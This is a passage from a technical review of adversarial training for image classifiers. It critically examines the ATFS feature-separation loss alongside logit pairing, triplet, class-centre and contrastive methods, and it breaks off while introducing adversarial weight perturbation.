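$$\mathcal L_{FS}(i)=\frac{1}{|P_i|}\Big(\eta_1\log s_{ii'}+\eta_2\sum_{j\in C_i}\log s_{ij}\Big)$$

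Here *i*′ is the other version of the same image, $C_i$ contains the remaining nodes of the same class, and $|P_i|$ is the number of positive links. Training maximises the expression above.

The paper presents the logarithmic version as a simplification, but it also changes the goal by favouring equal shares. Two positive links with shares of 0.4 and 0.2 have the same total as two with 0.3 each, but their average logarithm is lower, at −1.26 compared with −1.20. The network therefore can't make up for one poorly matched example by matching another very closely.

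The weight η₃ does not appear in the final loss. Li and colleagues set it to 1, but any other value would have given the same results. Negative links still affect the loss because they are in the denominator of the softmax, where their weight is always one. For η₃ to have an effect, the negative terms in the denominator would have to be multiplied by it.

Suppose image 1 has the following similarities to the other nodes:

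| Links from image 1 | Number | Similarity | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own adversarial version | 1 | 0.9 | 16.8% |
| Rest of its class | 4 | 0.6 | 12.5% |
| Other class | 4 | 0.2 | 8.3% |

With η₁ = η₂ = 1, the average logarithm over the five positive links is −2.02. If the similarity to the other class falls from 0.2 to −0.2, the average rises to −1.91, even though the positive links' similarities stay the same.

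The derivative of the loss gives the strength of the pull or push on each link. With equal weights, the upward pull on a positive link is 1/5 minus its share, and the downward push on a negative link equals its share. The links within the class each get a pull of 0.075, while the link to image 1's own adversarial version gets only 0.032 because that similarity is already high. Each negative link gets a push of 0.083. More similar pairs get a stronger push, so a dog whose similarity to a cat is 0.6 is pushed away 1.65 times as strongly as a truck whose similarity is 0.1. In this respect, ATFS works against the grouping of related classes that Bai and colleagues found in robust networks.

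### Why perfect separation still leaves a loss

The average reaches only −1.71 even with perfect separation, where all five positive links have a similarity of 1 and all four negative links have a similarity of −1.

Most of this remainder arises because the five positive links share a total of at most 1, so one can have more than 20% only if another has less. Their average log share is therefore at most log(1/5), or −1.61. The rest comes from the limited range of cosine similarity. Even at a similarity of −1, a negative link adds exp(−1), about 0.37, to the denominator, and the four negative links together keep almost 10% of the total share.

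With more than two classes, the class features cannot all point in opposite directions. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) shows that a closely related loss is lowest when the classes form a regular simplex, the arrangement of full neural collapse. For ten classes, the similarity between any two is then −1/9. A standard ResNet-18 can't quite reach this arrangement, because its second-to-last layer outputs averages of non-negative values. The similarities therefore cannot fall below zero, and the ceiling in the five-image example drops to −1.87.

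The ceiling is much lower in a realistic batch. In a batch of 130 images, 13 from each of ten classes, every node has 25 positive and 234 negative links. If all the features were identical, the average would be −5.56. The ideal simplex would raise it only to −4.63, and the positive links would still have just a quarter of the total share. A loss value therefore means little unless it is compared with the ceiling for the same batch.

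Many contrastive losses divide the similarities by a small constant, called the temperature, before the softmax, but the published ATFS formula does not. A temperature of 0.1 would give the positive links a share of more than 99.9% in the ideal arrangement. It would also concentrate the push on the most similar images from other classes, whereas ATFS spreads it fairly evenly over all images from those classes.

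### The training procedure

The full objective combines the new loss with an adversarial training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \ \alpha\sum_{i}\ell_{\text{adv}}\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big)\;-\;\beta\sum_{v}\mathcal L_{FS}(v)$$

The first sum covers the attacked images and the second covers every node, clean and adversarial. (The paper's description of its experiments swaps the two symbols. Here β always weights the feature loss.) For each mini-batch, training follows these steps:

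1. PGD attacks every image, using the current weights, with ten steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
2. The network computes features for the clean and the attacked images.
3. The class labels determine which pairs have positive and negative links.
4. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights to reduce the combined loss.

The method should add little computation, since an extra pass over the clean images and a table of similarities require far less than ten PGD steps.

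With standard adversarial training as the base loss, the clean images have no cross-entropy loss and affect training only through their features. Li and colleagues also used TRADES and MART as the base loss. Both already penalise differences between the predictions for a clean image and its adversarial version, which is similar to what the η₁ links do.

### Results

Li and colleagues trained for up to 120 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 75 and 90. They chose β from five values between 0.01 and 0.5, and kept η₁ adjustable. The main comparison uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack:

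| Training | Clean | PGD (20 steps) | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.27% | 49.44% | 48.18% | 46.30% |
| Standard + ATFS | 83.74% | 51.99% | 53.02% | 48.03% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 50.55% | 48.41% | 47.95% |
| TRADES + ATFS | 81.88% | 52.24% | 49.72% | 48.66% |
| MART | 83.07% | 53.25% | 49.46% | 47.93% |
| MART + ATFS | 82.79% | 54.50% | 50.12% | 48.39% |

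Under AutoAttack, ATFS adds 1.73 points to standard adversarial training, 0.71 to TRADES and 0.46 to MART. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.5 points, and differences between training runs add to that. The paper gives error margins for the other attacks, but these are at most 0.07 points, so they probably come from repeating an attack on the same network. The gain over standard adversarial training is probably real, but the gain over MART could be due to chance.

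ATFS helps least when the base method already encourages similar predictions on clean and attacked inputs, so part of its benefit over standard training may come from the η₁ links rather than from separating the classes. The SVHN results fit this explanation less well, because TRADES gained as much as standard training there. The following table gives each accuracy without and with ATFS for SVHN and for a wide network (WRN-34-10) on CIFAR-10. The TRADES baselines use β = 5 on SVHN and β = 6 for the wide network.

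| Setting | Base method | Clean | PGD (20 steps) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Standard | 91.49% to 89.95% | 52.71% to 58.82% | 44.07% to 45.89% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 89.82% to 90.30% | 56.83% to 58.86% | 48.14% to 49.93% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | MART | 92.02% to 91.79% | 57.76% to 57.25% | 47.20% to 48.40% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Standard | 87.20% to 85.27% | 46.84% to 56.00% | 44.04% to 51.60% |
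| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92% to 85.17% | 55.34% to 56.24% | 53.08% to 53.42% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | MART | 83.62% to 84.64% | 56.35% to 58.78% | 51.69% to 52.69% |

AutoAttack accuracy rose in all nine comparisons across the two tables. This consistency is better evidence than any one of the small gains, though the comparisons are not fully independent because they share some baselines and settings.

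Clean accuracy fell with ATFS in five of the nine comparisons, including all three with standard adversarial training, although Li and colleagues write that ATFS significantly improves both clean and robust performance. The changes range from a loss of 1.93 points to a gain of 1.02. Naturally trained networks are about ten points more accurate than adversarially trained ones on clean CIFAR-10 images, so ATFS barely changes this difference.

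They also compared ATFS with two methods that use self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from tasks that need no class labels. SS-OOD, which trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, reached 46.67% accuracy under AutoAttack with the ResNet-18. RoCL reached only 40.12% after fine-tuning, six points below ordinary adversarial training, so outperforming it is little evidence for ATFS.

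### Why the gains depend on the attack

ATFS gained more under PGD than under AutoAttack in eight of the nine comparisons. The largest discrepancy is on SVHN, where it added 6.11 points to standard adversarial training under PGD but only 1.82 under AutoAttack. Under PGD, standard adversarial training with ATFS is two points more robust than TRADES alone, but under AutoAttack it is more than two points less robust.

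ATFS therefore seems to make networks harder for PGD to attack without improving their robustness by as much. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes one way this can happen. An attack's loss may have two parts, such as one that lowers the correct class's score and one that raises another class's. If one part's gradient is much larger than the other's, it can steer the attack in a poor direction even though the gradients show no obvious problem. Li and colleagues did not test for this, so it is only a possible explanation.

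The CW results are odd too. This attack also uses PGD, but it maximises the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit instead of the cross-entropy. It is usually the stronger attack. When Croce and Hein compared losses for PGD, average measured robust accuracy was 4.4 points lower with the CW loss than with cross-entropy. Yet the ResNet-18 with standard training and ATFS scored higher under CW (53.02%) than under PGD (51.99%). In every other row for that network on CIFAR-10, the CW score is lower.

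The same method has a second anomaly in the wide network, where its accuracy is 51.10% under CW but 51.60% under AutoAttack. A single PGD-based attack should rarely lower accuracy more than AutoAttack's combination of four attacks. A misprint or differences in the attack settings could explain either figure. The CW scores for this method are best left out of any comparison.

### The strength of the baselines

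The gain of 7.56 points under AutoAttack in the wide network is by far the largest in the ATFS paper, and it depends on an unusually weak baseline. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how much ordinary training settings affect robustness on CIFAR-10 and found that weight decay, which works like an ℓ2 penalty, mattered most. ATFS and its baselines used a weight decay of 0.0002, but Pang and colleagues found that 0.0005 was considerably better.

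| Training | Weight decay | AutoAttack, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Li and colleagues | 0.0002 | 46.30% | 44.04% |
| Standard + ATFS, Li and colleagues | 0.0002 | 48.03% | 51.60% |
| Standard, Pang and colleagues | 0.0002 | not given | 48.72% |
| Standard, Pang and colleagues | 0.0005 | 48.51% | 52.19% |

At the same weight decay, Pang and colleagues' baseline for the wide network is 4.7 points higher than Li and colleagues'. ATFS would improve on that higher baseline by less than three points. With the better weight decay, plain adversarial training slightly outperforms ATFS on both networks.

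The two sets of experiments differ in other ways. Pang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs, lowered the learning rate later, and reported the checkpoint with the best accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. Choosing checkpoints this way inflates the result only slightly, by about 0.2 points in Rice and colleagues' experiments. ATFS also had 1.2 points more clean accuracy with the ResNet-18, but 0.8 points less with the wide network.

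Weight decay also matters for TRADES. In the wide network, raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved AutoAttack accuracy by 2.9 points, from 50.94% to 53.83%, while ATFS added 0.34 points to TRADES. A better weight decay and the feature loss might still help independently, but nobody appears to have tried them together, and the gains from combining training changes often do not add up. Pang and colleagues saw this with label smoothing, weight decay and smoother activation functions.

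Some baselines may not come from the same training procedure. The TRADES figures for the wide network, 84.92% clean and 53.08% under AutoAttack, are identical to those Pang and colleagues list for the publicly released TRADES network. MART's clean accuracy with the ResNet-18, 83.07%, also matches the figure in the original MART paper. If these are released networks, the comparison mixes the effect of ATFS with the effects of differences in the training schedule and the number of training images.

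### Did better separation cause the gains?

Li and colleagues used heat maps to check whether the feature loss had its intended effect. Each cell shows the average similarity between the features of two classes. Compared with standard adversarial training, ATFS made features more similar within each class and less similar between classes. A new t-SNE plot also showed more distinct classes, with clean images closer to their adversarial versions.

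This confirms that the loss changes feature similarity as intended. It is weaker evidence that the change improved robustness, because a network trained on feature similarity would probably improve on that measure whether or not it became more robust. Two experiments that varied the weights in the loss come closer to testing whether the change caused the improvement in robustness.

In one experiment, they fixed the cross-entropy weight at 1 and raised β from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by up to 4.2%, with no obvious loss of clean accuracy. This exceeds the 2.55-point gain under PGD in the main table, perhaps because this experiment allowed a higher weight. The result shows that the feature loss as a whole has an effect, but not which of its links is responsible.

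The other experiment varied η₁, the weight of the link between a clean image and its adversarial version. A small increase improved robustness, but a larger one reduced it. Li and colleagues conclude that the links between different images of a class must contribute to robustness, since a high η₁ outweighs them.

The five-image example shows how this could happen. Doubling η₁ raises the pull on image 1's own adversarial version from 0.032 to 0.198 and lowers the pull on the rest of its class from 0.075 to 0.051. Once η₁ exceeds about 4, the loss starts to push images of the same class apart. But in the batch of 130 images, with the same similarities, η₁ would have to exceed about 158, because the many negative links make up most of the total.

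Too much weight on η₁ could also do harm for another reason, such as making the features insensitive to details that distinguish the classes. A cleaner test would remove the same-class and different-class pairs from the loss and penalise only the distance between clean and adversarial features. If most of the gain remained, that would suggest separation contributes little to it.

### Boundary thickness

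The last piece of evidence is boundary thickness, a measure from Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*. It is the average distance over which a network changes its mind between two classes. They take a random training image $x_r$ that the network assigns to class *i*, attack it until it resembles some other class *j*, and follow the straight line from $x_r$ to the attacked image $x_s$. Thickness is the length of the part where the network's preference for *i* over *j* lies between two thresholds:

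$$\Theta=\mathbb E\Big[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1\mathbf 1\{a<p_i(x(t))-p_j(x(t))<b\}\,dt\Big]$$

The thresholds *a* and *b* were 0 and 0.75 in the experiments with natural training. If the attacked image is 4 units from the original and the difference in probability lies in this range for 60% of the line between the two images, the thickness is 2.4.

Li and colleagues measured a boundary thickness of 2.21 for standard adversarial training, 2.60 for MART, 3.04 for TRADES with β = 5 and 3.23 for ATFS. They write that earlier work had proved a thick boundary necessary for robustness, but the evidence from Yang and colleagues is mostly a correlation. Yang and colleagues varied adversarial training in five ways, including early stopping, weight decay and cutout, and found that networks with thicker boundaries had smaller robust generalisation gaps.

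Their own formula for linear classifiers shows that a boundary can be thicker without the classifier being more robust. With thresholds of 0 and 0.75, the thickness is 1.95 divided by the length of the weight vector, so the weights (2, −1) give 0.87 and the weights (1, −0.5) give 1.74. Both classifiers make the same decisions, with or without an attack, but the second has a thicker boundary because it is less confident. ATFS may have thickened the boundary partly by lowering the network's confidence. In the ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10, TRADES, MART and ATFS also differ by only 0.1 points in accuracy under AutoAttack, although their thickness ranges from 2.60 to 3.23.

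### The effect on overfitting

Li and colleagues presented ATFS as a response to severe overfitting, but their tables do not measure overfitting. They used 1,000 validation images to choose the best checkpoint for every method, which has the same effect as early stopping. This makes the comparison fairer, but without results from the end of training, readers cannot tell whether ATFS reduces the late fall in robust accuracy. They also reported no robust accuracy on training images, so the size of the robust generalisation gap is unknown.

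Yang and colleagues found that boundaries in naturally trained networks became thinner after each drop in the learning rate, which is also when robust overfitting tends to begin. Measuring thickness before and after the drop would have shown whether ATFS prevents this thinning, which might have been indirect evidence of its effect on robust overfitting. However, the published values cover only one checkpoint per method.

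The feature loss may not prevent the late fall in robust accuracy, because it acts only on training images. Su and colleagues found that standard adversarial training produced tight clusters on training images, but these did not carry over to test images. ATFS may only produce these clusters sooner. Li and colleagues linked to their code, but no independent replication seems to have followed ATFS to the end of training.

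## What have other feature-based remedies achieved?

ATFS is one of many methods that add a loss on features or logits to the classification loss. The simplest compare an image only with its own attacked copy. Others compare single images from different classes, an image with the centre of each class, or all the images in a batch. Their main results give one accuracy per network rather than separate accuracies for the best and last checkpoints, so they do not show whether any of these losses reduces the fall in robustness late in training. The results do show how much each loss raises robust accuracy, although several early reported gains disappeared under stronger attacks.

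### Pairing an image with its attacked copy

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, argued that ordinary adversarial training leaves out useful information. It teaches the network that a clean image and its attacked copy belong to the same class, but not that they are more alike than any other two images of that class. Their method penalises the difference between the logits *z* of the two versions:

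$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(x_i')\big\|_2^2$$

Here *J* is the classification loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and *m* is the number of images in the batch. The added term does not push classes apart.

TRADES makes a similar comparison, but between class probabilities. The logits (5, 1) and (3, −1) give the same probabilities, so the TRADES penalty is zero, while the pairing loss is 8. Dividing every logit by ten also makes the pairing loss a hundred times smaller without changing any decision. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) therefore argues that logit pairing works partly as a penalty on large logits.

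Kannan and colleagues reported these robust accuracies under PGD and, on ImageNet, the worst of several attacks:

| Dataset | Network | Budget | Adversarial training | With logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet | 76.5/255 | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| SVHN | RevNet-9 | 12/255 | 44.4% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 16/255 | 3.9% | 27.9% |

The ImageNet attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker had to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class.

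They also tried pairing random clean images, which usually belong to different classes. This pulls classes together, yet it too seemed to make networks robust on digits and SVHN. They suspected that smaller logits were responsible. On digits, penalising the size of the logits directly ("logit squeezing") worked better than pairing clean images.

Most of these gains did not hold up in later tests. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a released ImageNet network with up to 1,000 PGD steps, where Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten. The network's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with the published 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that their published figure came from different networks, which they had not released. Plots of the loss around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes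 made the loss surface bumpier, in which case PGD needed more steps but still found an adversarial example.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks and varied the attack's step size, number of steps and number of random starts. The table gives robust accuracy for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one.

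| Training | PGD, 10 steps, one start | PGD, 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing of random clean images | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training, half the images clean | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training, all images attacked | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 19.0% | 6.4% |

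Logit squeezing performs best under the weak attack but gives almost no protection against the strong one. Adversarial logit pairing adds 3.2 points when half the training images are clean, but nothing when all of them are attacked. The 3.2-point gain has a standard error of about 1.3 points because the test used only 1,000 images. On Tiny ImageNet, adding pairing to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains were real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface.

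### Triplets

Triplet losses also push classes apart. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, used t-SNE plots to see where attacks move an image's features. In ordinary adversarially trained networks, most attacked trucks that the network mistook for birds lay inside the group of real birds. Their loss therefore compares three images:

$$\max\Big(0,\ D\big(h(x_a'),h(x_p)\big)-D\big(h(x_a'),h(x_n)\big)+\alpha\Big)$$

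The attacked image $x_a'$ should have features *h* closer to those of $x_p$, a random clean image of its own class, than to those of $x_n$, the most similar clean image in the batch from another class. The distance *D* is 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity, and α is the required margin.

Suppose the attacked image has a similarity of 0.6 to $x_p$ and 0.7 to $x_n$, and the margin is 0.1. The distances are 0.4 and 0.3, so the loss is $0.4 - 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2$. If the similarity to $x_n$ falls to 0.5, the loss reaches zero and stops pushing the image away from $x_n$. A triplet loss can therefore leave cats closer to dogs than to trucks, whereas ATFS keeps pushing classes apart however far apart they are.

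*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training with Triplet Loss* (2019) earlier used the clean copy of the same image as $x_p$. This amounts to pairing each image with its attacked copy and pushing the attacked copy away from another class.

Mao and colleagues tested several versions on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 starts |
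|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% |
| Triplets, random image from another class | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| Triplets, most similar image from another class | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

With 20 starts, logit pairing gains only 0.8 points over standard training, and triplets with a random negative gain 0.3. Triplets gain 4.8 points when the negative is the most similar image from another class. Such images probably come mostly from related classes, so this result is some of the better evidence for pushing related classes apart, contrary to the grouping penalty of Bai and colleagues.

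Much of the gain also remained under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured 47.41% for this network, 2.6 points less than Mao and colleagues had reported. Standard training reached only 45.21% against the weaker attack, so the true gain is probably at least two points.

### Class centres

Comparing an image with one centre per class avoids the need to choose suitable pairs. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, gave each of the *k* classes a centre *c*, which the network learns along with its weights. For an image with features *f* and class *y*, the added loss is

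$$\|f-c_y\|-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|f-c_j\|+\|c_y-c_j\|\Big)$$

The first term pulls the image towards its own centre. The sum pushes it away from the other centres and the centres away from each other. Mustafa and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 for 200 epochs with cross-entropy alone, then applied this loss at several depths in the network. They reported robust accuracies of 46.7% on CIFAR-10 and 36.1% on CIFAR-100 under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.03.

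They supported the method with a simple argument. If an attack can move an image's features by at most a distance *r*, and the features of different classes are always more than 2*r* apart, no attack can make one class look like another. The argument is sound, but the loss only increases the distance between classes and does not keep *r* small.

Suppose features lie on a line, two classes have centres at 2 and −2, and an image of the first class has the feature 1.5. The loss is 0.5 − (3.5 + 4) = −7. Multiplying all the features and centres by ten lowers the loss to −70. The classes are now ten times as far apart, but an attack also moves the features ten times as far, so the network is no more robust.

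If the last layer's weights stay the same, larger features produce larger logits, which can make PGD attacks fail without making the network more robust. Mustafa and colleagues wrote that their experiments ruled out this kind of problem, but one of their CIFAR-10 networks had a robust accuracy of 0.28% when Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. Among separation methods, this is the clearest case of reported robustness that came from a weak test.

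Hassanin, Radwan and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks*, combined a similar loss with an extra layer that collects features from several depths of a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, they reported 74.5% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, compared with 70.45% for the class-centre loss alone and 64.67% for the extra layer alone.

These figures may be unreliable because the baseline evidently failed. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.0% under PGD, while such networks usually reach 45% to 50%. Under FGSM it scored 2.2%, below the naturally trained network's 21.4%. The published loss also has a sign error. It adds the distances to the other classes' centres, so minimising it would pull the classes together. Hassanin and colleagues plotted validation accuracy during training and described it as rising with the class-centre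 loss, but did not report figures for the best and last checkpoints.

### Supervised contrastive losses

A supervised contrastive loss compares each image with every other image in the batch. For an image with scaled features $z_i$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

where $P_i$ contains the other images of the same class and τ is the temperature. The ATFS loss has nearly the same form.

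Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested whether supervised contrastive loss helps without adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and attacked it with FGSM. At a budget of 0.01, the contrastive loss raised accuracy from 19.7% to 20.4%. When they trained the network with cross-entropy first and added the contrastive loss afterwards, accuracy fell from 20.2% to 19.8% at the same budget, and from 8.2% to 7.1% at a budget of 0.03.

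Differences below one point could be due to chance, and FGSM is too weak an attack to establish robustness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later fall may come from overfitting or from features that did not adapt well enough to the contrastive loss. Another possible reason is that the contrastive loss acted on the output of two extra layers that the classifier does not use, so classes could be well separated there but not in the features that determine the prediction.

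A more successful method also uses the contrastive loss inside the attack. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, argue that ordinary attacks leave some non-robust features unchanged, so the network can go on relying on them. Their method, WSCAT, searches for the perturbation that maximises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+\beta\,\ell_{\text{con}}(x')$$

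The first term is the TRADES attack. The second is a contrastive loss, which is large when the attacked image's features are unlike those of other images in its class. The attack therefore pushes the image's features away from those of its class, and training pulls them back. WSCAT groups images by the network's current predictions instead of labels, so it can also train on unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on datasets from which they had removed most of the labels. They compared WSCAT with PUAT, an earlier method that also uses unlabelled images, under AutoAttack at 8/255:

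| Dataset | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | PUAT | WSCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 46,000 | 44.46% | 52.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 17.41% | 21.87% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, 32 pixels wide | 10,000 | 116,100 | 5.31% | 7.27% |

WSCAT's gain on CIFAR-10 is large at 7.8 points under AutoAttack, though smaller than the 11.9 points under PGD. The contrastive term accounts for only part of it. WSCAT also gets better guesses for the missing labels from Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method in which a network learns from a running average of its own weights. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these guesses with those of an ordinary classifier, the harmonic mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under four attacks fell from 59.40% to 54.88%. RST, an older method whose guesses are similar to the ordinary classifier's, reached 49.21%. So nearly half of WSCAT's advantage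 over RST comes from better labels.

Trained on only the 4,000 labelled images, WSCAT had an AutoAttack accuracy of 30.00%, compared with 25.44% for TRADES and 29.68% for DMAT, another supervised method. The contrastive attack may therefore need many images to help much.

Raising the weight β improved the harmonic mean at first and then reduced it. Zhang and colleagues argue that too much weight on the contrastive term makes the attack also destroy robust features, which the network needs for classification. They used early stopping for every method, so their comparison does not show whether WSCAT reduces robust overfitting.

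### Rare classes and reweighting

Poor separation may do more harm when some classes have far fewer training images than others. In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) kept 5,000 training images in each of five CIFAR-10 classes and 50 in each of the other five. They trained a ResNet-18 and tested it on equal numbers of images from every class. Clean accuracy was about twice as high on the common classes as on the rare ones after natural training, and about 16 times as high after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had 0% clean and robust accuracy on three of the rare classes.

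The usual remedy is reweighting, which multiplies the loss on images of rare classes so that they have more influence on training. Wang and colleagues tried this with two classes, 5,000 cats and 50 horses. The approximate accuracies after adversarial training were:

| Test images | Equal weights | Horses weighted 150 times |
|---|---|---|
| Horses, clean | 0% | 60% |
| Horses, attacked | 0% | 50% |
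| Cats, clean | 100% | 60% |
| Cats, attacked | 100% | 50% |

Reweighting made the network much more accurate on horses but less accurate on cats. Average robust accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. In natural training, giving more weight to horses reduced accuracy on cats only slightly.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to feature separation. If two classes are fully separable, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent eventually reaches the boundary with the widest margin, regardless of the loss weights. If the classes overlap, any boundary misclassifies some images, and the loss weights determine which ones. In t-SNE plots of the training images, the two classes were well separated after natural training but mixed together after adversarial training. However, Su and colleagues found that attacked training images formed tight clusters after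 400 epochs of training on balanced datasets.

A simple model makes the argument precise. Inputs have *d* coordinates, each with mean η for the common class and −η for the rare one, and independent noise with standard deviation σ. The common class has *K* times as many training examples, and each rare example has weight ρ. The best linear classifier adds up the coordinates and predicts the common class if the sum exceeds

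$$b=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta}\,\log\frac{\rho}{K}$$

With equal weights, *b* is negative, which favours the common class. Setting ρ equal to *K* moves the boundary back to the midpoint. The boundary has to move further when the data are noisier.

The published formula has an extra factor of *d*, because the proof uses *d*σ instead of √*d*σ as the standard deviation of the sum. Multiplying every input by a constant also changes the paper's measure of separability, η/σ², so the theorems hold only for distributions with the same η. Neither mistake reverses the conclusion.

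Suppose the common class has 100 times as many examples. The table compares two cases. In one, the average sum for each class is three standard deviations from the midpoint, and in the other it is one standard deviation away.

| Separation | Weight of rare class | Error on rare class | Error on common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1 | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| 3 standard deviations | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
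| 1 standard deviation | 1 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1 standard deviation | 100 | 16% | 16% |

With reweighting, the common class loses almost nothing when the classes are well separated, but 16 points when they overlap. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a large enough *K*, poorer separation widens the performance gap between the classes when their weights are equal, and increases the harm to the common class when the rare one gets more weight.

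The model contains no attacker, and it does not fully explain the experiment with cats and horses. Even with poor separation, reweighting raises the model's average accuracy from 55% to 84%, but it did not improve the network's average robust accuracy. One reason may be that the model's classifier is derived from the exact distributions, while the network had only 50 images of horses to learn from, and giving those images more weight adds no information about other horses. Robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, so too little data may have caused some of the failure that Wang and colleagues attribute to poor separation.

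Their remedy, separable reweighted adversarial training (SRAT), adds the supervised contrastive loss to reweighted adversarial training. It applies the loss only to attacked images, whereas ATFS includes clean ones too. Training starts with equal weights so that the network can first learn to separate the classes. Reweighting begins at epoch 160 of 200, when the learning rate drops.

Wang and colleagues combined SRAT with three classification losses: cross-entropy, focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies well, and LDAM, which demands larger margins for rare classes. The fairest comparison is with training that uses the same loss and delayed reweighting but no contrastive term. The table gives robust accuracy without and with that term on CIFAR-10, under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, when the common classes have 100 times as many images as the rare ones. The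 figures for the common classes are calculated from the other two columns.

| Classification loss | Rare classes | Common classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.4% to 11.7% | 53.3% to 48.3% | 28.3% to 30.0% |
| Focal loss | 3.2% to 15.9% | 52.3% to 40.9% | 27.8% to 28.4% |
| LDAM | 16.3% to 18.9% | 46.5% to 48.1% | 31.4% to 33.5% |

Robust accuracy on the rare classes rose with all three losses. But with cross-entropy and focal loss, the common classes lost 5 and 11 points respectively, although better separation was supposed to protect them. Only LDAM improved both groups. Adversarial training without reweighting had an overall robust accuracy of 30.4%, higher than two of the three SRAT versions, but only 1.6% on the rare classes. Clean accuracy improved more consistently, for example from 52.8% to 62.9% with focal loss.

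On SVHN, adding the contrastive term to LDAM changed overall robust accuracy by less than half a point in all four settings and lowered it in three. Wang and colleagues suggest that LDAM already separates the features and that the two losses may interfere. Weighting the contrastive term too heavily could also reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. Separating features can therefore conflict with classifying them correctly, even when both losses use the same labels.

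t-SNE plots showed that SRAT separated the training images better. However, the evaluation used only PGD and didn't report separate results for the best and last checkpoints. Those results would have been especially useful because reweighting starts when the learning rate drops, which is often when robust overfitting begins. With only 50 images in each rare class and a large weight on each image, the network could easily memorise them.

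## Which remedies outside the feature space reduce the overfitting?

Early stopping selects the network at its peak robust test accuracy. Other remedies can raise that peak or prevent the decline after it. Preventing the decline is useful even if the peak stays the same, because clean accuracy often keeps improving late in training, and early stopping misses that improvement. Several remedies do one or both without adding a loss on features, by changing the weights, the labels, the activation function, the training data or the attack.

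### Adversarial weight perturbation

A network's loss depends on its weights as well as its inputs. The loss surface around the weights is flat if small changes to them barely raise the loss, and sharp if small changes raise it a lot.

Flatness could matter because test loss and training loss are slightly different functions of the weights. Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and its training loss has two low points. One is sharp, with a loss of 0.1 + 50(*w* − 1)², and the other is flat, with a loss of 0.3 + 2(*w* − 4)². If the test loss has the same shape but is shifted sideways by 0.1, the sharp point has a test loss of 0.60 and the flat one only 0.32, even though the sharp point has the lower training loss.

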